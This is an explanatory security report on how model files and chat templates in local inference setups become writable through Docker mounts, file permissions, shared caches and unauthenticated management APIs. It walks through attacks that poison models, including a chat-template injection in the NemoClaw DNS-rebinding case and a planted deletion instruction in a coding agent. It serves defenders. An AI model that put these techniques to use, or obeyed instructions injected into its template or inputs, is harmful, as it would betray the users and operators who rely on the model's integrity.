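# How model files become writable in local and semi-production AI inference, and what an attacker can do with that

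## Model files, containers and threat models

A language model that runs on someone's own machine is stored as an ordinary file on disk. An inference server is a program that loads this file and uses the model to answer requests. Common ones are llama-server, which is part of the open-source project llama.cpp; Ollama, which also downloads and manages models; and vLLM, which people mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs). Any other program with permission to write to the file can change the model. On local machines, several programs often have that permission because they share a models directory, which saves disk space and avoids downloading the same file twice. The risk depends on how the file is laid out, how containers share storage and how Linux controls write access.

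### What a model artifact contains

A model artifact is any file that the inference server loads as part of a model. Most of a model's data is its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it outputs. The server also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that the model works on; a chat template, which turns a conversation into the model's input; and a configuration, which describes the shape of the network. Some users add an adapter (such as a LoRA), a small file of extra weights that the server applies to a base model. vLLM usually loads a directory of separate files. llama.cpp and Ollama use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer data and chat template into one file.

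Single-file deployment is a design goal of GGUF, according to ggml's specification, *gguf.md*, which means that one file holds everything needed to load the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, had over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026.

A GGUF file begins with a short header that contains four bytes spelling "GGUF", the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. (A tensor is a block of weights, such as a matrix in one layer.) The metadata follow as a list of named values. Some describe the network, such as its architecture and number of layers. Others hold the tokenizer's vocabulary, and `tokenizer.chat_template` holds the chat template. The template is an executable program, usually written in Jinja2,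 a templating language with conditions and loops. As Fogel and colleagues point out, the server runs the template on every request, before any of the user's text reaches the model.

A table follows with one row per tensor, listing its name, dimensions, number format and offset, which is the position where its data start. The weights fill the rest of the file. Most GGUF files hold quantized weights, which have been rounded to a lower precision to save space. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and between four and five gigabytes at 4.5 bits.

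The layout has no field for a checksum or a signature over the contents. It has optional entries that ggml recommends for tracing a model's origin, such as the address of the source repository. But these are plain text in the same file, so anyone who can alter the weights can also rewrite the entries or leave them unchanged. In the specification packaged with ggml 0.9.7, matching an adapter to one exact base model is also still an open task.

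At start-up the inference server works through the file roughly in order. It checks the opening bytes and the version, reads the metadata, builds a network of the stated architecture and size, and sets up the tokenizer and the chat template. It then uses the table of offsets to find each tensor and makes the weights available in memory, either by copying them or by memory mapping, which makes the file appear as part of the program's own memory. For each request after that, the template turns the conversation into one text, the tokenizer turns the text into tokens, and the network computes the reply one token at a time. The server does all this with any file that parses correctly, and nothing in the format lets it distinguish the publisher's weights from somebody else's.

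### Containers, images and mounts

Many people run the inference server in a container. Docker's *What is a container?* describes a container as an ordinary process that runs in isolation, with its own files and its own view of the system. Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas each virtual machine boots its own complete operating system. Sharing the kernel makes containers quick to start, but it also makes their isolation weaker than a virtual machine's.

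The files inside a container come from an image, a read-only package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. When a container starts, Docker adds a writable layer on top of the image, and whatever the program writes goes there. Removing the container deletes that layer, so a model file of several gigabytes stored there would have to be downloaded again after every server upgrade. People therefore keep models in storage outside the container and attach it with what Docker calls a mount.

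Two kinds of mount matter here. A named volume is storage that Docker creates and manages, and that the user refers to by name. A bind mount makes a directory on the host machine (the computer running the containers) visible inside a container. According to Docker's *Keep data with volumes and bind mounts*, nothing is copied in a bind mount, and a change on either side is immediately visible on the other. Containers that share a volume also see each other's changes immediately. Docker's *Volumes* states that several containers can mount one volume at the same time, and whoever configures them can give some write access and others a read-only mount. Even the administrator account inside a container with a read-only mount cannot change the files, but another container with a writable mount of the same volume can still change all of them.

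### Ownership and permission bits

Even on a writable mount, Linux checks the permissions on each file. GNU's *Structure of File Mode Bits* lists three permissions: read, write and execute. Linux records these separately for the file's owner, other members of the file's group and everyone else. A common setting for a downloaded file lets the owner read and write it and everyone else only read it. Linux identifies each user by a number, the UID, which the kernel compares with the file owner's UID when a program asks to write. The administrator account, root, has UID 0 and can ordinarily write to any file regardless of its permissions.

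Directories have the same three permissions as files, but the permissions mean different things. Write permission on a directory lets a program create and remove files in it. A program that can write to the models directory can therefore delete a model file it has no permission to edit and put a different file in its place under the same name. Administrators can prevent this with the sticky bit, a directory setting that stops ordinary users from removing or renaming files unless they own the file or the directory. The sticky bit is common on shared temporary directories, but someone has to set it deliberately on a models directory.

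### The example server

This report illustrates these mechanisms with a hypothetical machine, the example server. It belongs to a small company and runs three containers. The first runs llama-server, an inference server that has loaded one GGUF file and answers questions from about twenty employees. The second runs the web chat interface where those employees type their questions. The third runs a notebook, a tool in which a developer writes and runs code from the browser. All three containers mount the same named volume, which holds the models.

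| Container | What it does with the models volume | Access it needs | Access it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Loads the model file | Read | Read and write |
| Chat interface | Downloads a new model when an administrator picks one | Write, now and then | Read and write |
| Notebook | Tests models and converts them to GGUF | Read, and write for its own output | Read and write |

The last column is the same in every row because nobody asked for anything narrower, and the arrangement works, so nobody has had a reason to revisit it. The chat interface and the notebook are co-located tools, meaning programs on the same machine that can reach the model directory or the server's management interface.

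The example server is in semi-production, meaning that real users depend on it but it still runs with the settings of a development machine. The term is informal and has no standard definition. A developer who tries out a model alone on a laptop can reasonably accept loose settings, since a mistake harms only that developer. A company that plans a public service will usually have somebody review the configuration first. When colleagues gradually start to rely on a trial, a mistake can harm them too, but the configuration may never get that review.

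### Integrity and secrecy

Discussions of securing model weights often concern theft. A company that has spent heavily on training a model and sells access to it has good reason to keep the weights secret. But anyone can download the weights of the model on the example server, so a thief who copied the file would gain nothing.

The colleagues rely on the file's integrity, meaning that it is the file they chose and nobody has altered it since. They may paste the model's answers into contracts or run code it wrote. If somebody changes the file, they are relying on a model that nobody at the company selected. For public weights, then, read permission matters little, and nearly all of the risk comes from write permission. Secrecy still matters for some files stored in the same place, such as an adapter the company trained on its own customer records.

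Publication also helps the defender, who can compare a file with the published original. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and for practical purposes any change to the file produces a different hash. As of January 2026, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* advised operators who cannot isolate their server to confirm that the hash of each downloaded artifact matches a known-good value. A match shows that the file was identical to the published one at the time of the check, but not that it stayed unchanged afterwards or that the published file was sound. Whether the published file was sound is a practical concern for GGUF, because the organisations that train models typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the quantized files that people run. Fogel and colleagues describe the result as an implicit chain of trust between the original provider and whoever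 repackages the model.

### Threat models

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, from whom, and what access the attacker is assumed to start with. The assumed access matters most, because without it almost any system looks either hopeless or perfectly safe, depending on how strong an attacker the reader has in mind. The US standards agency NIST defines *threat modeling* more formally in its glossary, as a form of risk assessment that models aspects of attack and defence for a particular thing, from a piece of data to a whole environment.

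A threat model also puts some attacks out of scope. Arkko gives an example in a document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. The threat model that the organisation adopted in 2003 assumes that an attacker has nearly complete control of the connection between two computers, but that the computers themselves are uncompromised. Encrypted downloads fit that model well. They protect a GGUF file on its way from Hugging Face to the example server, but not once it is on the disk, where the shared volume becomes a problem.

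Fogel and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who takes a genuine GGUF file, replaces the chat template and publishes the altered copy for others to download. This attacker has no access to the victim's machine and does not touch the weights. On the example server, by contrast, the company downloaded an unaltered file from a source it had good reason to trust, and the attacker changes it later through a program that already runs on the machine. Checking the download is a sensible defence against the poisoned copy, but it does not protect against the later change.

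In the example server's threat model, the thing to protect is the integrity of the model artifacts in the shared volume. The attacker has gained control of a co-located tool or has an ordinary account on the machine, and can do whatever that tool or account can do. The attacker does not have root on the host. Someone with root could replace the inference server itself, so the permissions on a model file would hardly matter.

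Software projects draw such lines too. The llama.cpp maintainers advise against exposing llama-server to untrusted networks, and they make the operator responsible for preventing models that run side by side from accessing each other's data. They also state that they do not count any of the topics in their secure-use advice as llama.cpp vulnerabilities. Their policy does not mention model directories that other programs can write to, but it seems to leave those to the operator as well. This is defensible for a volunteer project, which cannot know how people will arrange their disks. On the example server, however, it makes whoever wrote the container configuration responsible for protecting the model directory, which that person may not realize.

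The seriousness of the exposure depends on who can write to the file given the combined effect of mounts, ownership and permission bits, whether a change on disk reaches the running model or only the next one to start, what the change achieves, and what access the attacker needed to make it. Careless damage to the weights may simply make the model output nonsense, while a careful edit to the template may go unnoticed. A writable file adds a great deal of danger if a notebook login is enough to change it, but very little if the attacker already needs root on the host.

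## How Docker volumes, host directories and file permissions leave model files writable

Docker's defaults and the commands people copy from inference-server projects let all three containers on the example server write to the models volume. Linux file permissions could restrict this access but often don't, partly because people loosen them to get a download working.

### Docker's default

A bind mount gives the container write access to the host's files by default, according to Docker's *Bind mounts*. Whoever starts the container must add the `readonly` (or `ro`) option to make the mount read-only. Named volumes are also writable by default. In Docker's example of inspecting a newly attached volume, the output contains `"RW": true`, which means the container can read and write.

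The default suits most uses of mounts. A database has to write to its storage, and a container that compiles a program has to save the result where the developer can access it. A program that uses a GGUF file normally only reads it, but Docker has no way to detect this.

Many people describe their containers in a file for Compose, a Docker tool that starts several containers together. In Docker's example, one short line with the volume's name and a path attaches a volume. Repeating that line under three services produces the arrangement on the example server. Adding `:ro` to one of those lines would make that mount read-only, but everything works without it.

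Bind mounts and named volumes differ in who else can reach the files. Docker keeps named volumes in its own directory, which only root can enter on an ordinary Linux installation, so other accounts on the host have to go through Docker or a container. A bind mount usually exposes a directory that people and programs on the host already use, so an attacker with an ordinary host account may be able to change the model without using a container, depending on the file permissions.

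### What the quick-start commands mount

As of January 2026, every command in llama.cpp's *Docker* guide that ran a model mounted a host directory at `/models` without making it read-only, so a reader who copied one unchanged got a writable mount. That includes the command for the `server` image, which contains only llama-server and loads a finished GGUF file. The image's build file, llama.cpp's *cpu.Dockerfile*, never switches to another user, so the server runs as root unless the operator chooses otherwise.

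Ollama's *Docker* attaches a named volume inside root's home directory. The command in vLLM's *Using Docker* instead mounts the host user's Hugging Face cache, where Hugging Face's software keeps the models it downloads. vLLM's image runs as root by default "for backward compatibility", though it also contains an ordinary user that operators can select. The April 2026 guide to SGLang, another GPU inference server, also mounts the host user's Hugging Face cache.

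LocalAI is an open-source server that can run models with several engines. The shortest command in its *Containers* guide mounts nothing, so anything the container downloads is lost when the container is removed. The guide therefore recommends mounting four writable directories. NVIDIA's *Software Requirements* for NIM, the company's line of ready-made inference containers, describes mounting a cache directory from the host.

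| Software | What the command mounts | Path in the container | Read-only? | User in the container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Host directory that the operator chooses | `/models` | No | root |
| Ollama | Named volume `ollama` | `/root/.ollama` | No | root, judging by the path |
| vLLM | `~/.cache/huggingface` on the host | `/root/.cache/huggingface` | No | root by default, UID 2000 on request |
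| SGLang | `~/.cache/huggingface` on the host | `/root/.cache/huggingface` | No | root, judging by the path |
| LocalAI, persistent set-up | Host directories or named volumes | `/models` and three others | No | starts as root, then UID 10001 |
| NVIDIA NIM | Host cache directory | `/opt/nim/.cache` | No | a non-root user in group 0 |

Third-party templates and guides also make the mounted directories writable. Unraid (2026), an operating system for home servers, offers ready-made container templates. Its llama.cpp template marks the model directory as `rw` (read and write), although users are expected to have already put a finished `model.gguf` there, and loading that file requires only read access. Its Ollama template also uses `rw`. WashU I2DB's *How To Run Open WebUI locally with Ollama*, a university guide, runs Ollama and the chat interface Open WebUI in one container and gives it two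 writable folders inside the user's Documents folder.

Some of these mounts hold more than model files. LocalAI's other three directories contain the engines that run the models, the configuration (including a file of API keys) and application data. vLLM suggests a second volume for compiled code, so that a new container doesn't have to recompile the model. Someone who can write to the engines or the compiled code may be able to change what the server executes, which is more direct than changing the weights.

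An operator who copies any of the commands in the table without changing it ends up with a writable mount. The guides don't show what share of deployments have writable mounts, since some operators will have added `:ro` later and others will have written their own configuration. Measuring that share would require inspecting running machines or the configuration files that people publish.

### Why the container keeps its write access

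The mount is writable mainly because the container that serves a model often downloads it too. In Ollama's guide, the user starts the container and then runs a model by name inside it, and Ollama downloads the model if it is missing. vLLM's command names a model on Hugging Face rather than a file, and the server downloads it at start-up. LocalAI warns that the server may download tens of gigabytes on its first start before it accepts requests.

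Conversion also needs write access. With llama.cpp's `full` image, one command downloads a model, converts it to the project's format and quantizes it, writing files to the mounted directory at each step. The guide tells readers to create a folder for models and "intermediate files", then uses the same writable mount for commands that only run the finished model.

Updates are another reason model directories are left writable. According to Docker's *Llama.cpp Gets an Upgrade*, when a new version of a model appeared at the same web address, llama.cpp used to delete the old file and download the new one from the start. A program that updates models this way needs permission to delete files from the directory as well as create them. Docker Model Runner, Docker's own tool for running models, also saves every download to a directory on the host when it runs in a container, according to its documentation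 on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go language packages.

The container needs write access for a few minutes while it downloads a model, and then perhaps not again for months. But Docker fixes the mode of a mount when it creates the container, so an operator who wanted write access only for the download would have to create one container to fetch the model and another to serve it. This isn't difficult, but it makes switching models less convenient, and few guides for beginners would include the extra step. A mount that is too permissive also causes no error, whereas one that is too restrictive makes the next download fail with an error message.

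An attacker who controls the inference server can already change its answers without touching the model file, but a restart or an image upgrade would remove those changes. Write access to the model directory lets the attacker make changes that survive both. The exposure grows when other containers mount the same directory, because an attacker can then alter the model through one of them without breaking into the inference server.

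### Which users can write: a worked example

On a writable mount, the file's permission bits still apply. Administrators usually write these as a number such as 0644, where the last three digits stand for the owner, the group and everyone else. Each digit is a sum of 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. In mode 0644 the owner's 6 means read and write, and the two 4s mean that everyone else can only read. (The first digit is for special settings such as the sticky bit.)

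Suppose a developer downloads a GGUF file to a directory on the host. The developer's UID is 1000, which many Linux distributions give to the first ordinary account. The developer owns both the file, which has mode 0644, and the directory, which has mode 0755. The developer then bind-mounts the directory into a container without the read-only option. A program's access to the file from inside the container depends on the program's UID and on how Docker translates that UID to the host.

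Docker on Linux normally doesn't translate user IDs (UIDs), so a process with UID 1000 in the container also has UID 1000 on the host, even if the two systems give that user different names. If UID 1000 owns the model file, the kernel treats the process as the owner and lets it write. A process with UID 1001 doesn't match the owner and can only read the file. The UIDs can easily match by accident. NVIDIA's guide to Dynamo, its software for running inference across many GPUs, mounts the host's Hugging Face cache into a container whose user, `dynamo`, has UID 1000. Docker's guide to llamafile, which packs a model runner into a single program, also creates a user with UID 1000.

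Root in the container can also write to the file, because Docker by default leaves it the Linux capability to ignore permission bits. The default llama.cpp and vLLM images run as root, so the file's permission bits do not stop them from writing to it. Closing the developer's home directory to other users does not help either, because the container accesses the mounted directory directly, without passing through the directories above it.

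User-namespace remapping, an optional Docker setting, changes these results by giving containers a separate block of UIDs on the host. If the block starts at 100000, root in the container becomes UID 100000 on the host, UID 1000 becomes 101000, and UID 1001 becomes 101001. The developer's file belongs to none of these UIDs, so all three processes can only read it. Container root can still ignore permission bits, but only on files whose owner and group are in the container's block.

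In rootless Docker, an ordinary user runs the Docker daemon, the background program that creates containers, and root in the container becomes that user on the host. If the developer with UID 1000 runs the daemon, container root owns the file and can write to it. UID 1000 in the container becomes a high number on the host, such as 100999, and can only read the file, although it could write to it under ordinary Docker.

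| Process in the container | Ordinary Docker | User-namespace remapping | Rootless Docker, run by host UID 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| root (UID 0) | Read and write | Read | Read and write |
| UID 1000 | Read and write | Read | Read |
| UID 1001 | Read | Read | Read |

The table applies to a bind mount of a file created on the host, but on the example server the containers downloaded the models into a named volume. With remapping, a file that one container created as UID 1000 would belong to UID 101000 on the host. UID 1000 in the other two containers would map to the same host UID, because Docker normally uses one block of UIDs for all containers. The three containers could still change each other's files, so remapping does little to protect containers that share a volume from one another, though it does help protect the host.

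The table also covers only Linux hosts. On macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs containers inside a virtual machine and passes files through a sharing layer, so file ownership may not follow these rules.

### Replacing a file that has no write permission

Setting the model file's mode to 0444 gives everyone read permission and nobody write permission, which prevents accidental changes. Under ordinary Docker, container root can still write to the file, and the file's owner can change the mode back. Any other user who can write to the directory can replace the file with a different model.

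Deleting or renaming a file changes only the directory's list of names, so the kernel checks the directory's permissions. Suppose the model has mode 0444 and belongs to UID 1000, but its directory has mode 0777, which lets everyone write to it. A process with UID 1001 can't open the model for writing, but it can rename the model and create a new file under the old name. The next time the inference server opens the model by name, it gets the new file. Setting the sticky bit on the directory would have prevented this.

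If the directory had been 0755, as in the worked example, UID 1001 could not have done any of this. The directory's mode therefore matters at least as much as the file's, and someone who checks only the model file may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

Replacing a file takes more effort than editing it, because the attacker has to write a complete model, usually several gigabytes, even to change a few lines of the chat template. An administrator who compares owners could notice that the new file belongs to UID 1001, although the attacker can give it mode 0444 so that it looks equally protected. A server that still has the old file open keeps using the old contents, so replacement and editing can take effect at different times.

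### How "permission denied" errors widen access

A container that runs as root rarely has trouble with permissions. Ricottone notes in *Docker Bind Mounts* that this can hide ownership problems. They appear when an operator switches the container to an ordinary user for safety and downloads stop working.

If the host directory in a `-v` option doesn't exist, Docker creates it. The Docker daemon normally runs as root, so root owns the new directory and a container user with UID 1000 can't write to it. The server then reports "permission denied" when it tries to save a model.

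The remedies for permission errors differ widely in how many other programs they give access to. A Chinese-language Docker guide by yeasy offers three: give the files mode 755, run the container as root, or run it with the host user's UID. Mode 755 lets other users read files and enter directories but not write, so it may fix a server that cannot load a model without fixing one that cannot download. Running as root removes the error, but also the protection that the operator wanted from an ordinary user. Matching the UID gives access to the fewest other programs. Hugging Face recommends it for NIM containers, where the cache should ideally belong to the user who starts the container. The container can then change anything in the cache that this user can change, but no other UID gains access.

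NVIDIA's own instructions for NIM grant write access through group 0, the root group. The container's user belongs to that group, so operators assign the whole cache directory to it and give it write permission on everything inside. This usually gives no additional users on the host access, but it can give other containers access. vLLM's optional non-root user also belongs to group 0, and operators following vLLM's instructions keep mounted caches writable by that group. Image builders have good reason to follow this convention, because some platforms, such as Red Hat's OpenShift, start containers under arbitrary UIDs and rely on group 0 for access to files. But under ordinary Docker, any container process in group 0 that can reach such a cache through a writable mount can change the models in it.

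NVIDIA's *Getting Started*, a guide for early-access users of one NIM container, goes further and tells the operator to let every user ("others") write to the cache directory. The command changes only the directory's permissions, so the files inside may keep mode 0644 and look normal in a listing. But without the sticky bit, any user who can reach the directory can rename anything directly inside it, including a whole model folder, and put something else there under the same name.

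LocalAI avoids "permission denied" errors in its container by changing the owner of the data directories to UID 10001 at start-up, before it drops root, so it doesn't need looser permissions. On a bind mount, though, the user who downloaded the files on the host no longer owns them and may get the same error.

On the example server, the chat interface runs as root and downloads the models, so root owns the files. The notebook runs as UID 1000 and could not write to the volume when the developer first tried to save a converted model. The developer fixed this by setting the directory's mode to 0777, which also let anyone with access to the notebook replace the model that twenty colleagues use. Upgrading the containers doesn't undo the change, because the mode is stored with the directory in the volume.

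### Shared download caches

Containers can also end up sharing model files through the Hugging Face cache without anyone planning it, unlike in the example server, where somebody set up the shared volume deliberately. The vLLM, SGLang and Dynamo commands all mount `~/.cache/huggingface` from the host, so a user who tries the three servers one after another gives three containers write access to the same models. Programs on the host that use Hugging Face's Python library also store their downloads there by default.

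Sharing the cache avoids repeated downloads, but the commands mount the whole cache, not only the model the new server will run. A container started to test a small model with 0.6 billion weights can therefore change every other model the user has downloaded. The cache may also contain the user's Hugging Face access token, which is stored there by default. An attacker who obtains a token with write permission could also alter the models the user has published.

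Hugging Face's software stores the contents of each cached file under a name derived from a hash, and each version of a model has a folder of links to these files. An attacker can change what a server loads by altering a stored file or redirecting a link. An administrator can use the hash in the name to check a large file, but servers do not normally recompute it when they load a model.

llama.cpp used to be separate from all this. llama-server can download models itself, and Debian's *llama-server*, the program's manual page, lists an option that shows the models in its cache. For a long time this was a directory of llama.cpp's own. The project has since moved downloads from Hugging Face to the standard Hugging Face cache, so that other tools can use them. A GGUF file that llama-server downloads on the host now lies in the directory that the vLLM and SGLang commands hand to a root container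 with write access. The user may never have meant the two servers to have anything to do with each other.

When llama-server runs in a container, its cache is inside the container, and other programs can't reach it until someone mounts a directory there. An operator who wants to keep the downloads will mount one, and the obvious choice is the host's existing Hugging Face cache.

### Network shares

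A team with several GPU machines may keep its models on a network share so that each machine doesn't need its own copy. Docker can mount the share as a volume, which is writable by default like any other volume. Some of the permission checks then happen on the file server, and their results depend on the type of share.

NFS, the usual choice for sharing files between Linux machines, generally relies on the same UIDs as a local disk. In the common configuration, the storage server accepts the UID that the client machine reports. Many NFS servers treat a client's root user as an anonymous user with few rights, but under ordinary Docker, root in a container can get around this by switching to another UID. If it switches to UID 1000, it can write to a file owned by that UID, and the storage server cannot distinguish it from the developer.

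A client machine connects to a Windows-style share (CIFS, which Samba also provides) with one username and password, and the storage server treats everything done through that connection as the work of that account. The client also has to show Linux permissions for the files, and it often takes them from the mount options. Docker's example sets files and directories to 0777, so every user in every container that mounts the volume writable can write to the share, provided the account itself has write access.

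Network storage also gives operators a reason to loosen permissions again. LocalAI cannot change the owner of files on some network mounts, so the fix in its guide is to make them writable for UID 10001 on the storage side. On NFS, any process that can present UID 10001 from a machine with access to the share can then write to them.

The number of possible writers also grows with the number of machines. Even if the inference server mounts the share read-only, a notebook on another machine can still change the model through its own writable mount. Inspecting the inference machine will not reveal this, so an administrator has to check the storage server's settings and every machine that can connect to it.

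## Other programs that can write to the model directory

A program that can write to a model directory becomes dangerous if it misbehaves or someone else takes control of it. A co-located tool can change the files directly if it has a writable mount or a suitable account on the host. It can also send a request to the inference server's management interface, the web addresses (endpoints) that other programs use to make the server download, create or delete models. The server then changes the files with its own permissions, so the tool needs only a network connection to the server.

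### Notebooks

A notebook runs whatever code its user types, so anyone who gains access to it can do everything that the account running it can do. Jupyter, the most widely used notebook software, also offers a terminal in the browser. Jupyter requires a token or password by default, but people who run it on a private network sometimes turn that off. On the example server, where the models directory has mode 0777, an intruder could use the notebook to replace the GGUF file.

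In 2022 Aqua Security recorded an attack on a decoy server whose Jupyter notebook was open to the internet. The attacker opened a terminal and created a Python script that encrypted the files under a chosen path and then deleted itself. This was ordinary ransomware, unrelated to AI, but a script with the same access could overwrite a single model instead, and the owner would take much longer to notice.

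### Image generators and their extensions

ComfyUI is a popular program for generating images locally. Much of its usefulness comes from third-party extensions, which are Python code that runs inside ComfyUI with all of its permissions. Some extensions load language models, for example to write image descriptions, and users tend to keep all their large models on one disk, so ComfyUI and the inference server can easily end up using the same model directory.

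In June 2024, users discovered that ComfyUI_LLMVISION, an extension that claimed to connect ComfyUI to language models, was stealing passwords from their browsers. The extension ran under the user's account, so it could have changed any model the user could change. There are no reports that it did, and the thieves probably valued passwords more than altered models.

A legitimate extension can also bring in harmful code through the libraries it depends on. In December 2024, attackers published versions of Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, that contained a cryptocurrency miner. A widely used ComfyUI extension depended on that library, so some ComfyUI users unknowingly installed the miner.

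### Chat interfaces that install models

Open WebUI lets administrators download models and upload their own GGUF files from the browser. This is convenient for a small company because nobody needs to log in to the machine to add a model. But an attacker who steals an administrator's password can also install a different model under a familiar name, without exploiting a software flaw.

Flaws in the upload feature can extend this access to more people and more files. In Open WebUI 0.3.8, the model upload endpoint chose where to save a file based on the file name sent by the browser, without checking that name. A name containing a path to a parent directory could make Open WebUI save the file outside its upload folder and overwrite another file (CVE-2024-7034; CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws). On the example server, the chat interface runs as root with a writable mount, so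 a similar flaw would expose every model in the volume to overwriting.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. It usually runs under the developer's account, so file permissions let it change any model file the developer can change. Many agents ask for confirmation before they run a command, but developers often turn confirmation off for long tasks.

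An agent also acts on text that other people wrote, such as documentation or a web page, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text. In July 2025, somebody added such an instruction, to delete the user's files and cloud resources, to the public code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent. Amazon published the altered version, later withdrew it, and said that a syntax error had kept the instruction from running. If the instruction had run, the agent could have deleted the models in the user's Hugging Face cache, which is in the home directory.

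### Built-in tools in llama-server

In 2026 llama.cpp added tools to llama-server that let a model read, search, write and edit files and run shell commands. An operator has to enable some or all of them with the `--tools` option. The project's documentation calls the feature experimental and warns against enabling it in untrusted environments.

The tools run inside llama-server, so they have its UID and its mounts. If the company enabled the shell or file-writing tools on the example server, the model could change its own GGUF file and every other model in the volume. An employee could ask it to, or it might follow an instruction hidden in a document an employee pasted in. An operator who assumes llama-server only reads models may not expect this. Mounting the volume read-only would prevent these changes.

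### What Ollama's management interface allows

Any program that can reach Ollama's interface can manage the stored models. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, by the Oasis Security researchers Itach and Luz (2026), explains that the interface has no authentication, so it asks for no password, key or other proof of identity. The same port, 11434, handles both questions to a model and requests that change models.

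| Endpoint | What a request does |
|---|---|
| `/api/create` | Creates a model, or overwrites an existing one, including its chat template and system prompt |
| `/api/pull` | Downloads a model, including from an address that the requester chooses |
| `/api/copy` | Saves an existing model under another name |
| `/api/delete` | Deletes a model |
| `/api/push` | Uploads a model from the server |
| `/api/show` | Returns a model's details, including its template and system prompt |

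By default, Ollama listens only on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which blocks connections from other machines but not from tools on the same machine. On Linux, Ollama's installer normally creates a separate user that owns the model files. Other accounts cannot edit those files directly, but they can still send Ollama requests to overwrite or delete the models.

Changing a chat template through the interface also takes much less work than replacing a whole GGUF file. Ollama stores its own version of the template in a small separate file, and `/api/create` can combine a new template with the existing weights.

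If the example server switched from llama-server to Ollama, a narrower mount for the notebook would no longer be enough to protect the model files. Compose connects the containers in one configuration file to a shared network by default, so code in the notebook could send requests to Ollama even without a mount of the models volume. The chat interface's login page would not block these requests, because they would go directly to Ollama.

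Attackers already use these endpoints. The security company Akamai described an attack that began with requests to `/api/create`. In one request, the attackers told the model to download and run an installer. In another, they created a custom model whose template contained commands they wanted to execute. They were trying to install malware on the machine and apparently had no interest in the model's answers, but the same endpoint can be used to silently alter a model.

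Other inference servers also have management functions. LocalAI can install models on request and checks for an API key only if the operator has set one. vLLM can load adapters while it is running if an operator enables this, but its documentation warns about the risk of doing so in production.

### A model download that could write any file

In 2024, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Ollama's handling of `/api/pull` requests, which it named Probllama (CVE-2024-37032). The model name in a pull request can include the address of a registry, a server that distributes models. The registry first sends a manifest, which lists the model's files and identifies each by a hash. Ollama used this identifier to decide where to store the file, but did not check that the identifier was a hash.

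An attacker could set up a registry that sent a file path in place of the hash. Ollama then wrote the downloaded contents to that path, outside its model directory. A single request to pull a model let an outsider write to any file that Ollama's account could write to. The attacker could also read files by then telling Ollama to push the model back to the hostile registry, which made Ollama send the contents of the file at the chosen path.

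An attacker who can write files as root can usually run code too. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) describes how an attacker can save a shared library and then alter a system file so that Linux loads the library into every new process. Ollama starts new processes often, so the library would soon run. In many installations this would not give the attacker full control of the system, although LeakIX concludes that it always does. Ollama's Docker image runs as root, but the attacker would at first control only the container and the host directories mounted in it. Outside Docker, the account that the Linux installer creates cannot change system files.

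Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34. It is still a useful example of how a damaging request to a management interface can look like routine maintenance, because a monitoring program would have recorded an ordinary model download.

### NemoClaw and the malicious web page

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw, an AI agent, inside a sandbox that limits its access to files, the network and other programs. NemoClaw can get the agent's model from Ollama on the developer's own computer. In August 2026 Itach and Luz showed that a web page could rewrite this model if the developer merely opened the page (CVE-2026-65105).

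The sandbox runs in a Docker container, which normally cannot reach a service that listens only on the host's loopback address. NemoClaw therefore started Ollama with the address 0.0.0.0, which made it listen on all of the computer's network interfaces. The on-screen message, "Using Ollama on localhost:11434", was accurate but incomplete, because every other device on the local network could also send requests to Ollama.

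Ollama's header checks still made an attack from a web page on the internet harder. Ollama checks the `Origin` header, where the browser names the site that sent the request. It accepts requests from sites on an allowed list and requests whose origin matches the address they are sent to. Ollama can also check the `Host` header, which contains the name the browser used for the server, and reject names that aren't local. It added the `Host` check after Doussot (2024) reported an earlier attack of the same type in *Technical Advisory*, written for the security firm NCC Group.

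But Ollama skips the `Host` check whenever it listens on an address other than loopback, possibly because other machines can refer to a shared server by names Ollama can't predict. When NemoClaw chose 0.0.0.0, it switched off this protection, which Ollama had added in 2024.

The attacker could then use DNS rebinding. DNS translates a site's name into a network address, and the name's owner chooses that address. The victim opens a page on the attacker's site, served on port 11434. The attacker then changes the DNS entry so that the name leads to 127.0.0.1, the victim's own computer. When a script on the page sends another request to the same name and port, the browser treats it as a request to the page's own site and delivers it to the victim's Ollama. Both headers contain the attacker's name, so they match and the `Origin` check lets the request through.

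With that access, the script fetched the model's chat template, added an instruction and saved the result through `/api/create`. Itach and Luz had first considered changing the model's stored system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. This would have failed with OpenClaw, whose own system prompt replaces the stored one. But Ollama applies the template to everything it receives, and the altered template appended the attacker's text to every system message. The rest of the template stayed the same, so the agent's tools kept working.

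The researchers demonstrated this by sending the agent the same prompt before and after a visit to the page. The second answer contained a marker specified in the hidden instruction. The model was outside the sandbox, which worked as intended throughout.

Luz told The Hacker News that the researchers ran the complete attack on macOS with Firefox (*A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw*, 2026). The publication knew of no real attacks as of 25 August. Chrome could block the attack, because since late 2025 it has restricted requests from public websites to local addresses. That restriction would not stop another device on the same network, which can contact Ollama without a browser.

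### NVIDIA's response

NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 25 August 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo*, NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10 and listed NemoClaw for Linux up to version 0.0.25 as affected. Luz, however, told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux, and that Windows users had only received a warning.

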